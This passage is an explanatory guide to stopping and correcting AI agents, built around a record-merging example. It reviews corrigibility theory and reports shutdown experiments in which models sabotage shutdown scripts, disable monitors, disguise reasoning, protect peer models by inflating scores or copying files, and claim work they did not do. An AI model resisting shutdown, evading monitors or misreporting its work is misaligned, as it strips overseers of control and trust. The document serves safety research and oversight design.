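Undoing a merge requires preparation, because the merged record may no longer show which details came from whom. The harness could save a copy of both records before each merge. At 2,000 characters a record, the copies for 4,000 pairs take up about 16 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to store. A program that restores one pair a second can then undo the 300 wrong merges in five minutes instead of 75 hours. It can also compare the saved dates of birth to find merges in which they differ, though this will miss wrongly merged twins.

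The program also has to undo the most recent merge first. If the agent merged record A into B and then B into C, the program has to separate B from C before separating A from B. If a customer places an order after their record was wrongly merged, the old copies don't show whose order it is, so a person has to decide.

A compensating transaction cannot recall a sent email, so holding emails until morning is more useful than any later repair. The same is true of payments and anything else that leaves the company's systems.

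### Saved progress and restart

A harness that saves its progress after every completed pair can restart at the next one. It should save the list of completed pairs separately from the conversation, because if the midnight summary dropped the instruction about dates of birth, reloading that conversation would bring the fault back. A new run should begin with the original instructions and the saved list.

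Saving can also fail. Khan reported a fault in LangGraph where, after a crash during saving, one computer repeated a completed step and another that crashed at the same point did not. To prevent this, the harness can give every merge a unique number and have the database tool reject any number it has already processed, so that repeating a request does no harm.

Whoever takes over also needs a handover report that gives the reason for the stop, the last completed pair, every call with an unknown result, the emails still in the queue and the changes made since the fault probably began. The harness should compile these facts from its log, because agents often claim work they haven't done, as Smyth and colleagues found, and because a cut-off agent can't write a report. If the agent can still respond, its account of what it was trying to do may help explain the log.

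Work can also resume too soon, as OpenAI's hacking tests did in early July. After the breach, OpenAI was more careful and paused model output for research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a more limited way of running code and reviewed each workload separately. Some workloads resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes. In September, the company paused training of its most capable models again after a configuration error gave a model limited internet access. The Insider reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet.

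The manager can set similar conditions for her own task. Before a restart, she should know what caused the stop, test the correction on the pairs that went wrong, and settle every half-finished pair. She should also revoke the old run's credentials so that a leftover process can't resume merging alongside the new run. She shouldn't accept the agent's assurance in place of a correction. IBTimes UK reports that Yue's agent apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but a later summary could drop that promise, just as a summary can drop an instruction.

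Even then, the new run should start small. If the agent still gets one merge in ten wrong, a first batch of 45 merges has a 99% chance of including at least one error. The agent needs less than six minutes to make them, and the manager can check them in about the same time before she allows any deletions or emails. She can be strict because the duplicates can wait another night. A long pause does more harm to a company whose agent answers urgent support requests, so that company needs people or simpler software ready to take over while it investigates.

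## Designing agents that have no reason to resist interruption

A harness can cut off an agent that ignores a request to stop, but an agent that works against the cut-off, for example by copying its credentials or editing the harness's settings, is harder to stop. Researchers have therefore looked for goals and training methods that would give an agent no reason to interfere. Most of their results concern idealised agents that maximise an explicit score, which a language model does not have.

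### Why an agent might avoid a stop

Suppose the merge agent scores one point for each pair it clears and always picks the option with the highest expected score. At three in the morning, 1,500 pairs remain, just enough to fill the time until six. The agent estimates a 30% chance that the manager is about to press Stop. If it carries on, its expected score is 0.7 × 1,500 = 1,050. If it first disables the Stop button, which takes as long as clearing ten pairs, its expected score is 1,490, so it disables the button.

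An agent can resist interruption without wanting to survive. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Stuart Russell's version of the point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same reasoning also favours less obvious ways of avoiding a stop, such as deleting a puzzled customer's reply before the manager reads it.

Simple penalties and rewards don't solve the problem. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes an agent on a grid that must cross a tile that sometimes sends a shutdown request. If the designer forbids the agent to refuse requests, it detours to a button that blocks them. If the designer rewards it for accepting requests, it loops back over the tile to trigger one. Similarly, a merge agent that earned 2,000 points for being stopped could collect them by making an alarming mistake.

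### What a corrigible agent should do

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the word "corrigible" for an agent that accepts correction and shutdown. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates their five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It does not stop people from pressing the button.
3. It does not press the button itself or cause someone else to press it.
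4. Any agents it creates also respect shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives a broader list from the same work, under which the agent should also not deceive or manipulate its programmers and should tend to repair broken safety measures.

The second and third requirements are hard to meet together. An agent that expects more from continuing than from being stopped has a reason to prevent the stop, while one that expects less has a reason to cause it.

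### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

Interruptions can also cause an agent to learn the wrong behavior. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes inside. Half the time it rains while the robot is outside, and someone shuts it down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. Fetching a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside even though its owner wants the boxes brought in.

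Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's choices rather than an event in its environment. They call an agent safely interruptible if its own choices still approach those that would be best with no further interruptions.

Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After a step that earns reward r and leads to situation s′, each method moves its estimate towards a target:

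Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually comes next.

Suppose the discount γ, which sets how much later rewards count, is close to 1. For a robot standing outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and going back empty-handed is worth 0. An operator sends the robot back on wet days, which are half of all days. Q-learning always uses the higher value, so it rates stepping outside at about 1 despite the interruptions. Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot actually takes, which is 1 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, an average of 0.5. Sorting boxes inside earns 0.6, so the Q-learning robot keeps going out and the Sarsa robot stays in.

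The proof that Q-learning is safely interruptible requires that the agent can still try every action in every situation often enough. Interruptions therefore can't be certain from the start, though their probability can rise towards one. Orseau and Armstrong also showed how to modify Sarsa to make it safely interruptible.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that a version of Sarsa also ignores interruptions if its target uses the action the agent would have chosen instead of the one imposed on it. This version remains "on-policy", meaning that it learns about the behaviour it follows, whereas Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning that it can learn the best behaviour while following another. The distinction therefore doesn't explain why Q-learning and standard Sarsa respond differently to interruption, contrary to what Leike and colleagues,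 who built the gridworld tests, had suggested.

Langlois and Everitt found the strongest incentives to avoid supervision in methods that judge a whole policy by the total reward it collects. These methods can favour policies that steer away from supervision, for example by hiding from an overseer, and policies that avoid triggering it, for example by appearing harmless to a filter. Ordinary Sarsa creates only the first incentive. Training that scores a language model's finished runs seems closer to these whole-policy methods than to Q-learning, although Langlois and Everitt did not study language models.

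A safely interruptible agent doesn't learn to avoid interruptions, but it doesn't value the off switch either, so it has no reason to protect the switch. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designer has chosen the right reward, but the manager may press Stop because her instructions were wrong. Hudson adds that the approach works only if the agent's description of the world leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signals. A language-model agent may be able to read about its own Stop button in the harness's documentation.

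### Compensating the agent for a stop

Utility indifference, an idea from Armstrong that Soares and colleagues developed, deals with an agent that does know about its button. The designer adds a compensating term to the score whenever someone stops the agent:

compensation = expected score if it continues − expected score if stopped.

At three o'clock, the merge agent would earn an expected 1,500 more points if it continues and none if it is stopped, so the compensation for being stopped is 1,500. If the chance of a stop is p, its expected score is (1 − p) × 1,500 + p × (0 + 1,500) = 1,500, whatever p is. Disabling the button would still lose the agent ten points, so it leaves the button alone.

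But the agent also has no reason to keep the button working. If the button breaks and a repair would take as long as one pair, repairing it leaves 1,499 points and ignoring it leaves 1,500. So the agent ignores the broken button and has no reason to tell the manager. It would also disable a working button if that saved a little time.

The compensation must also be exact. If it were 1,600 points, the agent would gain 100 from a stop and have a reason to provoke one. If it were 1,400, the agent would lose an average of 30 points from a 30% chance of a stop, so it would come out ahead by giving up ten points to disable the button.

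### The off-switch game

An agent has a reason to keep its off switch working if it can learn something useful from a human pressing it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this in a game with one robot and one human. The robot is considering an action. It can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait for her decision, or switch itself off. Its goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it doesn't know how good the action is for her.

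Suppose a robot's action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always decides correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the robot does best by waiting for her decision, which has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

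Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better if the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot gains from the off switch just as anyone does from free information before a decision.

Real people make mistakes. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, she sometimes stops a good action or allows a bad one, and waiting is worth

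0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e.

This is more than 4 only while e is below one third. With a higher error rate, the robot does better to bypass her.

The limit on human error becomes much stricter as the robot grows more confident. If it is 99% sure that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so waiting is better only if the human errs less than about 2% of the time. A manager woken at 3 a.m. who gets 2% of her answers wrong is just over that limit. The merge agent that is 99% sure two strangers with the same false date of birth are one person would therefore have a reason to merge their records without her, although she might have caught the mistake.

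A robot that is completely certain defers only to a human who never errs. Sometimes a robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Designers could make robots less certain, but in their simulations, too much uncertainty made robots less useful, especially when they had more actions to choose from.

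All this assumes that the robot's goal is the human's good. Hudson calls building such an agent a difficult open problem. The merge agent that earns a point for each pair it merges doesn't have this goal, so pressing Stop gives it no information about its score. The game also covers only one decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another way to learn what the human wants, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

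The human also has to know enough to judge. Andrew Garber and colleagues studied a version in which the human and the agent each see only part of the situation. Nayebi reports that giving the human more information in that version can even reduce the agent's incentive to wait. An agent that has read two customers' order histories may likewise give little weight to an objection from a manager who hasn't read them.

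### Comparing only runs of the same length

Elliott Thornley asked in 2024 what agents in general would do with a shutdown button, whether or not they care about people. In his theorem, as Thorstad sets it out, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it. Thornley makes six assumptions, including that the agent has consistent preferences, plans by predicting its own later choices, and doesn't mind the act of tampering with the button. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will reliably press the button if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward.

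An agent could therefore leave the button alone only if it had no preference either way. Thornley proposes agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such a merge agent would rather clear 2,500 pairs than 2,000 by three o'clock, but would have no preference between stopping at three and stopping at six. It would still have no preference if the longer run cleared another 500 pairs, so nobody has to calculate an exact compensation.

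Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave like this in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. They scored the agents on two measures:

neutrality = −Σ P(l) × log₂ P(l)

usefulness = Σ P(l) × (coins collected in a game of length l ÷ most coins possible in that length).

P(l) is the chance that the agent chooses a game of length l. With two possible lengths, neutrality reaches its maximum of 1 when the agent chooses each half the time. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

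Thorstad objects that this approach can make agents much less productive. Suppose the merge agent can finish 1,000 pairs before its run ends at midnight, or all 4,000 if it files a routine request for more time. A neutral agent files the request half the time and finishes 2,500 pairs on average. It still gets the maximum score for usefulness, because 1,000 is the most it could have done by midnight. Adding more work that only the longer run can reach increases the loss without limit. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The manager would lose much less if she set the hours herself, because the loss arises only when the agent's choices determine how long the run lasts.

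Hudson also objects that such an agent plans for the longer run as if that run were certain, even if its chance of continuing after a shutdown command is tiny.

Thorstad also questions how much the theorem shows about agents that receive a request to stop. His dog would rather eat something foul it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent might similarly prefer to continue until somebody asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing would do harm, and the agent may also care about respecting it, which would violate Thornley's assumption about tampering.

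This reply works for an agent that cares what people want. For an agent that only counts pairs, a request to stop makes a stop more likely but changes nothing else. Thorstad mainly targets the argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe because nobody could shut it down. He holds that defenders of this argument still have to show that agents would be so indifferent to people.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

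Hudson's corrigibility transformation starts from almost any goal, including a bad one, and changes how the designer rewards it.

1. The designer lets the agent refuse a stop or a change of goal at no cost. Disabling the button then becomes a waste of time, since refusing is free.
2. For each action, the agent predicts the total score it would reach under its original goal if it took that action and refused every stop.
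3. The designer pays the agent that predicted score as soon as it chooses the action, whether it refuses stops or accepts them.
4. The designer adds a small bonus, δ, for accepting.

The agent pursues only this immediate reward, so stopping it later does not reduce that reward. The table applies the method to the merge agent at three o'clock, with a bonus of one point.

| What the agent does | Expected points under the original goal | Points after the transformation |
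|---|---|---|
| Carries on and refuses any stop | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Carries on and accepts a stop | 1,050 | 1,501 |
| Disables the button and refuses any stop | 1,490 | 1,490 |
| Disables the button and accepts a stop | 1,490 | 1,491 |

Under its original goal, the agent refuses to stop when told, but after the transformation its best strategy is to keep working and accept any stop. It doesn't need to care about the manager's interests, whereas the agent in the off-switch game does. Hudson proves that the method doesn't reduce performance before a stop arrives, as long as the agent's goal doesn't affect how the world responds to its actions. The agent receives the reward before the action runs, so it also has no reason to resist a halt partway through.

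The transformed agent still doesn't value the button. If repairing the button takes as long as one pair, the repair scores 1,500 and carrying on scores 1,501, so the agent leaves it broken. Hudson notes that the method doesn't strictly discourage ways of blocking a stop that don't lower the agent's score, so designers must make sure that every such way lowers it at least a little. An extended version penalises the agent for creating other agents that resist correction, but it needs a list of the actions that would create such agents.

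In one of Hudson's grid tests, the agent had to disable an unauthorised shutdown signal but accept an authorised one. Transformed agents usually did this, while agents trained by the other methods almost never did. In another test, the agent picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered a change of goal. A large reward for accepting changes worked nearly as well as the transformation, but agents trained with that reward often ignored ripe fruit beside them to go and trigger a goal change.

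### Putting obedience above the task

Nayebi argues that no single reward can meet all five of Soares's requirements in every environment where shutdown earns zero from then on, the agent can rewrite its reward to more than twice the highest genuine one, and some catastrophic situations still earn positive reward. An agent that adds up future rewards will avoid shutdown whenever continuing earns more than zero, even in a catastrophe, and it has a strong reason to rewrite its reward before anyone stops it. This doesn't contradict Hudson's result, because Nayebi's proof covers agents that give later rewards some weight, and Hudson's transformed agent gives them none.

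Nayebi's solution gives the agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority: wait for permission, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid side effects (measured much as in attainable utility preservation), and do its task. Each objective has a weight, and the weights must be far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a breach of a higher objective. For example, suppose waiting scores +1 and acting without permission scores −1, with a weight of 10, while the task scores between −1 and +1, with a weight of 1. Acting without permission then loses 20 points and can gain at most 2 on the task.

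Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, such an agent always waits for approval when it can. In the merge task, the manager would then have to approve every call, which would take her longer than doing the job by hand. She could have the agent wait only before deletions, but then the guarantee would not cover its other calls.

A second theorem covers many decisions in a row and allows for errors in learning the objectives, but its conditions are too strict for a long task. The required gaps between the weights are possible only if the agent values each step at less than an eleventh of the one before. If it values each at a twelfth, the limit on the chance of failure includes a factor that grows about twelvefold with every step. After the five calls for one pair, that factor is already about 22,600, so the limit is useful only if the errors are tiny. Ranking the objectives may still be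 sensible, but this proof gives the manager no assurance about a whole night.

Obedience also doesn't guarantee a good result. Nayebi shows that an agent can meet the shutdown requirements and still do more harm than good, or be beneficial on average and still resist shutdown. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a combination of conditions in 2023, called shutdown instructability, that does guarantee that people are on average no worse off:

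- Obedience: the agent shuts down when the human tells it to.
- Vigilance: the human tells it to shut down whenever, given what she knows, continuing would be worse than stopping.
- Caution: an immediate shutdown does no harm on average.

In the merge task, a harness can force the agent to stop by cutting it off. But the manager can't watch for problems while she is asleep, and a shutdown between a merge and a deletion can cause harm. An agent that never resists a stop therefore solves only part of her problem. She also needs alarms that reach her and software that leaves every pair in a safe state.

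### Several agents under one manager

Agents that would each defer to a human when working alone may stop doing so when they work together. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) gives the example of a firm whose two advertising campaigns are each run by a separate agent. Each agent can launch its campaign without permission, ask the marketing manager, or scrap it. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the firm earns 40% of what the first would have earned alone plus 60% of what the second would have.

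Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, though neither is sure. The marketing manager knows the true profits and usually picks the better option. The table gives the profit the first agent expects.

| The first agent's choice | If the second agent scraps its campaign | If the second agent launches its campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0.48 | −0.10 |
| Ask the manager | 0.49 | −0.18 |
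| Scrap | 0 | −0.48 |

On its own, the first agent does slightly better by asking. But if the second agent launches and the first asks, the manager may run the second campaign alone, which the first agent expects to lose money. By launching too, the first agent forces the two campaigns to share the budget. The second agent has a similar reason to launch if the first does, since it then expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from asking. Both launching is the only pair of definite choices in which neither agent gains by changing its choice alone.

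Agrawal and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the value of two actions together is the sum of their individual values, because each agent's comparison between acting and asking is then the same whatever the other does. A small departure from that rule can be enough to make it happen. In one version of their model, an agent defers if it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. An agent that expects 0.4 defers when alone, but if two actions together bring an extra 0.15, its own contribution rises to 0.55 and it no longer defers.

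The advertising example doesn't show how often real agents would behave this way, because its margin is thin and the agents choose simultaneously without communicating. It does give the manager another reason to assign all records that may belong to one customer to the same agent, because when agents share customers, the value of one agent's merge depends on what another does. If eight agents handle unrelated customers, the total value of their merges is close to the sum of the individual values.

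### What applies to language models

Developers train language models on text and then on rewards for good answers or finished tasks. The trained model doesn't look up a score before it acts, so a theorem about score-maximising agents applies only as far as the model chooses as those agents would. Thornley's theorem requires only that an agent have preferences of a certain kind, and researchers could test whether a model's choices meet some of the theorem's assumptions, such as consistency. The proofs about Q-learning and Sarsa cover methods that keep an estimate for every situation and action, which is impossible for a model that reads free text.

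Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried in 2023 to work out how likely a trained agent is to choose shutdown in a new situation. They assumed that the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. For every such function that favours shutdown, they could swap two rewards to get one that favours continuing, as long as the agent cares enough about the future. Shutdown therefore has at most an even chance, and less when there are more ways to continue. Thorstad replies that trained models carry over what they have learned, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. This is a good objection to treating all the reward functions as equally likely, but it doesn't show that models have learned to accept being stopped.

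Nayebi proposes ways to measure his five objectives in current language models but doesn't present test results for them. He would measure deference by the probability that the model produces a stop token. He says the measures of honesty and side effects work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens but would need richer data for agents that use tools for hours.

Hudson tested the transformed goal on language models by describing it in their instructions. Three models received programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The instructions warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it caught them doing so. When the models' goal was simply to pass and they knew they could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73% of runs. With the transformed goal, they disabled it in 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They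 still tried to exploit the tests about nine times in ten, so accepting a shutdown did not make them honest about the task.

There was no comparison with a plain instruction to leave the monitor alone, which might have worked just as well. Hudson expects training a model on the transformed reward to have a more lasting effect than a prompt, even if the model doesn't really pursue a goal, because training would always reward accepting a stop more than refusing it. Nobody has yet shown this for a language model.

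The manager can't retrain her model, but she can avoid giving it a target that conflicts with being stopped. Instead of "clear all 4,000 pairs by six", she could write that a run she stops counts as a success and that the agent must never act to prevent a stop. If an agent still interfered in 1% of runs, as in Hudson's test, it would do so about four times a year on a task that ran every night. The harness therefore has to keep the Stop button, the credentials and the log where the agent can't change them.

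## Testing whether an agent stops

Even if the agent can't access the Stop button, the manager doesn't know what will happen when she presses it. She can find out by stopping trial runs on a copy of the database. She learns little from one successful trial, though, because an agent's response can depend on who asks it to stop, in what words and at what point in the job.

### What a test has to vary

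The manager should test the exact words she plans to use, because "wrap up soon" lets the agent decide when to stop and "make no further tool calls" does not.

She should also send them from the same place. A stop instruction can appear in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, in a user's message, or in a tool result. In Munirathinam's halt tests, two models mentioned the notice in their reports only when it came as a message in the conversation. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a study of agents that protect each other, includes tests that put the instruction to comply in a company policy document and in the user's prompt.

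The effect of a stop's timing is easy to confuse with the effect of how much work is left. At 10:30 p.m., the merge agent has a short conversation and 3,750 pairs left, while at 5:30 a.m. it has a long conversation and 250 pairs left. If it ignores a stop at 5:30 a.m., it may have lost an instruction in a summary, or it may be continuing because it has almost finished. A trial that starts a new conversation with only 250 pairs would help separate these explanations.

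A trial with a single agent also can't show whether a stop reaches the helpers, or whether agents behave differently when others are running.

### Palisade's shutdown experiments

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, first reported the best-known shutdown tests in 2025. They gave each model a list of maths problems and a command that fetched the next one. Partway through, the model received a notice that requesting the next problem would start a script to shut the machine down. The model could make the request and leave the work unfinished, or interfere with the script and carry on. A run counted as resistance if the model got past the shutdown and kept working.

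In an early round, OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, according to News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*. The full study covered thirteen models. Thorstad reports that the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs without an instruction to allow shutdown. When the user's message included that instruction, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The table combines the figures for Grok 4 from Thorstad and News Ghana.

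| What Grok 4's instructions contained | Runs in which it resisted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about allowing a shutdown | 92.6% |
| An instruction to allow it, in the user's message | 72% |
| An instruction to allow it, in the system prompt | 97% |
| A clarification that this applies even if it interferes with the task | 67% |
| A statement that this takes priority over any other instruction | 2% |

Moving the instruction to the system prompt made it less effective, even though developers generally train models to give the system prompt more weight than a user's message. The reason is unclear. Grok 4 resisted under those conditions, and so did OpenAI's smaller o4-mini, in 23.4% of 1,000 runs. A manager who tests a stop rule in a chat message and then moves it to the agent's standing instructions therefore has to test it again.

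Thorstad gives several reasons not to infer too much from this. The study used one task, in which continuing hurt nobody, and most of the resistance that persisted despite an instruction came from one model, though the o4-mini result weakens that last point a little. One maths exercise is also weak evidence about existential risk, which is his subject. The manager needs much less evidence to justify a precaution, since she is only deciding whether to rely on a sentence in a prompt.

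### Survival, the task or an unclear instruction

There are three main explanations for the resistance. The model may tend to preserve itself, it may have a strong drive to finish its task, or it may have received two conflicting instructions with no indication of which comes first. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* compared them by changing one part of the test at a time. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version.

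| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority over the maths | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown request sent after the model submits its answers | 100% |

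DeepMind counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, even an attempt to hand in the answers early, so the 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the other 93% of runs. Palisade counted only successful interference. The manager also has to choose what to count. If the merge agent writes a note about its progress after she presses Stop, she might record that separately from a further merge, so that harmless tidying doesn't hide the failures she cares about.

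The last version is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive, because it removed only the unfinished task and left the shutdown just as final. It fits the other two explanations equally well. The versions with a clear priority favour the third explanation, as does the model's written reasoning. Whenever it failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it wrote that it needed to complete its task or save its progress. Given the same clear instructions, o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs.

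This doesn't settle the matter for every model, because DeepMind didn't test Grok 4. That model resisted shutdown in 67% of Palisade's runs, even though its instructions covered the case where shutdown interfered with the task, which looks more like a drive to finish than a misunderstanding. DeepMind's clarified prompt also made two changes at once, telling the model which instruction took priority and telling it to keep requesting problems. Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than DeepMind's in DeepMind's setup. Palisade also found more resistance when it warned models that they would never run again. DeepMind's wipe-and-replace version didn't reproduce that result once the priority was clear.

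One commenter on the DeepMind post objects that a model that obeys a clear instruction may still reason that staying on helps it finish, but give the instruction more weight. An instruction about shutdown would then not prevent other harmful steps that also help with the task, and the manager would again have to list them one by one. Another commenter accepts that models treat a shutdown as an obstacle to the task, but sees no evidence here of a general tendency to preserve themselves. The experiment can't show which view is right, because it tested only one kind of obstacle.

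BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a one-week replication on o4-mini. With Palisade's instruction in the system prompt, the model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, with a 95% interval from 8% to 22% that overlaps Palisade's. With DeepMind-style instructions, it resisted in none of 100 runs. If the true rate were still 15%, the chance of seeing no resistance would be about one in ten million, so the new wording clearly mattered. But the system prompt, the user's prompt and the framing of the questions all changed together, so the replication doesn't show which change reduced the resistance.

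DeepMind regards the original behaviour as an accident risk, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm. If the agent merges a customer's records after it should have stopped, the customer suffers the same harm whatever the explanation. But the remedy depends on the explanation, because better wording can fix an unclear instruction but may only hide a drive to finish the task.

### When users change the request

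A manager may want to change the job without ending it. She might write, "Leave the business accounts alone from now on," and expect the agent to continue with the rest. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao et al., 2026) introduces InterruptBench, a benchmark that tests how agents handle such changes. It uses 165 tasks on five kinds of website, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum. The agent starts with a flawed request. At 60% of the usual run length, the user adds a missing requirement, corrects a mistake or withdraws a detail.

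When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 44% and Mistral Large 3 completed 23%. Most successes came within about ten actions of the message. An update rarely made an agent fail a task it would otherwise have completed. With added requirements, this happened in one to five of the 165 tasks, depending on the model.

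These rates reflect both the difficulty of the task and the difficulty of adapting to an update. In the runs without an interruption, the agent never received the missing information, so those runs don't measure how often it would have succeeded with a correct request from the start. Some of the 45% of tasks that Opus failed may have been too hard for it even with a correct request.

One example is more useful to the manager than the averages. An agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user gave a new starting point. In the failed run, the agent didn't update the form on the map page, so its answer still used the route from the old starting point. In the successful run, it updated the form and calculated both times again. The merge agent could fail the same way, by acknowledging the message about business accounts and then continuing through a list it had drawn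 up at ten o'clock.

The manager's test should therefore check the records rather than the agent's reply. If one pair in ten is a business account, the agent has already handled 250 of them by three o'clock and has 150 left. It should leave the 150 untouched and report the 250, since she may want to undo that work. InterruptBench doesn't test this reporting, because its updates never invalidate work already done. Its withdrawals also remove only a detail of the request, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether an agent obeys an order to stop altogether.

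### Agents that interfere with another agent's shutdown

In Palisade's tests, each agent faced its own shutdown. *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, a paper dated 23 September 2026 by Amelie Knecht and colleagues at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford, examines how agents respond to the shutdown of another agent. Financial Express reports that, across 17 models, agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs.

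According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), the researchers asked the agents only to explore their surroundings, so that a drive to finish a task couldn't explain any interference with shutdown. Interference was more common when there were more agents or the shutdown seemed more final, and less common when the target was an agent from outside the group. An explicit ban reduced interference but didn't end it, while presenting shutdown as a routine event reduced it considerably.

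Giving the agent an unrelated task almost eliminated the interference, but rates rose again when the task triggered the shutdown. This makes 38.3% a poor estimate for eight agents merging records, since an agent with nothing to do except look around has more reason to experiment with a shutdown mechanism than one with 500 pairs to compare. The figure is more relevant to a supervising agent whose job includes ending the runs of helpers that get stuck. The manager can have ordinary software end those runs instead. She can also tell the agents truthfully that a stopped run is routine and that the work will resume another night.

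*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes an earlier study of what its researchers call peer preservation. Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, led the study with colleagues there and at UC Santa Cruz. They placed a model in a fictional company and asked it to grade another model's work or manage the other model's files. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody told the first model to prevent this, but it could read about its past interactions with the other model.

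All seven models in Kahn's account protected the other model in some runs. Some raised its score above the shutdown threshold, while others disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the files elsewhere. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of runs when the documents described a good relationship. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task and argued against the shutdown. A refusal also leaves the other agent running, but at least the manager finds out. Gemini 3 Pro also protected itself more often when another model was present, disabling its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of runs with a peer and 1% without.

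*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, the researchers' paper, covers an eighth model and reports that protection was stronger towards cooperative peers but also occurred with uncooperative ones. The highest rates come from particular combinations of model, scenario and relationship, so they don't describe a typical run. The documents about a trusted partner may also lead the model to continue a familiar kind of story. The explanations the researchers consider include role-playing, imitation of the training data, an idea of harm that safety training has stretched too far, and a genuine tendency to preserve other models. Song says her team doesn't know which is right.

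Google DeepMind's findings give another reason for caution. Kahn reports that in March 2026 its researchers traced earlier cases of models scheming to save themselves largely to prompts that stressed the importance of the goal. The behaviour almost disappeared without that language, which companies' real prompts hardly ever contain. Song replies that her team's prompts didn't contain it either. Her team also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied a peer's files when it ran in two harnesses that developers use for real work. Her reply answers the objection about wording, but the company and the relationship in the scenarios were still invented.

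The manager can test for a mild version of this with her own agents. Suppose one agent reviews another's merges, and the harness ends the other agent's run if the reviewer finds mistakes in more than 5% of them. She plants 20 wrong merges in a set of 200. If the reviewer finds 18 when nothing depends on its report but only nine when its report could end the other agent's run, it has kept the reported error rate at 4.5%, just under the limit. She should repeat the comparison several times, because a single low count could be an ordinary mistake.

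### What a clean record proves

Suppose the manager stops 20 trial runs and the agent obeys every time. If it fails to stop with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

An agent that ignores about 14% of stop instructions, or one in seven, still has a 5% chance of obeying all 20 in a 20-trial test. A clean record therefore rules out only failure rates above 14%, at 95% confidence. At a 14% failure rate, someone who needs to stop a real run once a month would see a failure about every seven months.

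Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 5% and solving for n gives the number of clean trials she needs:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p).

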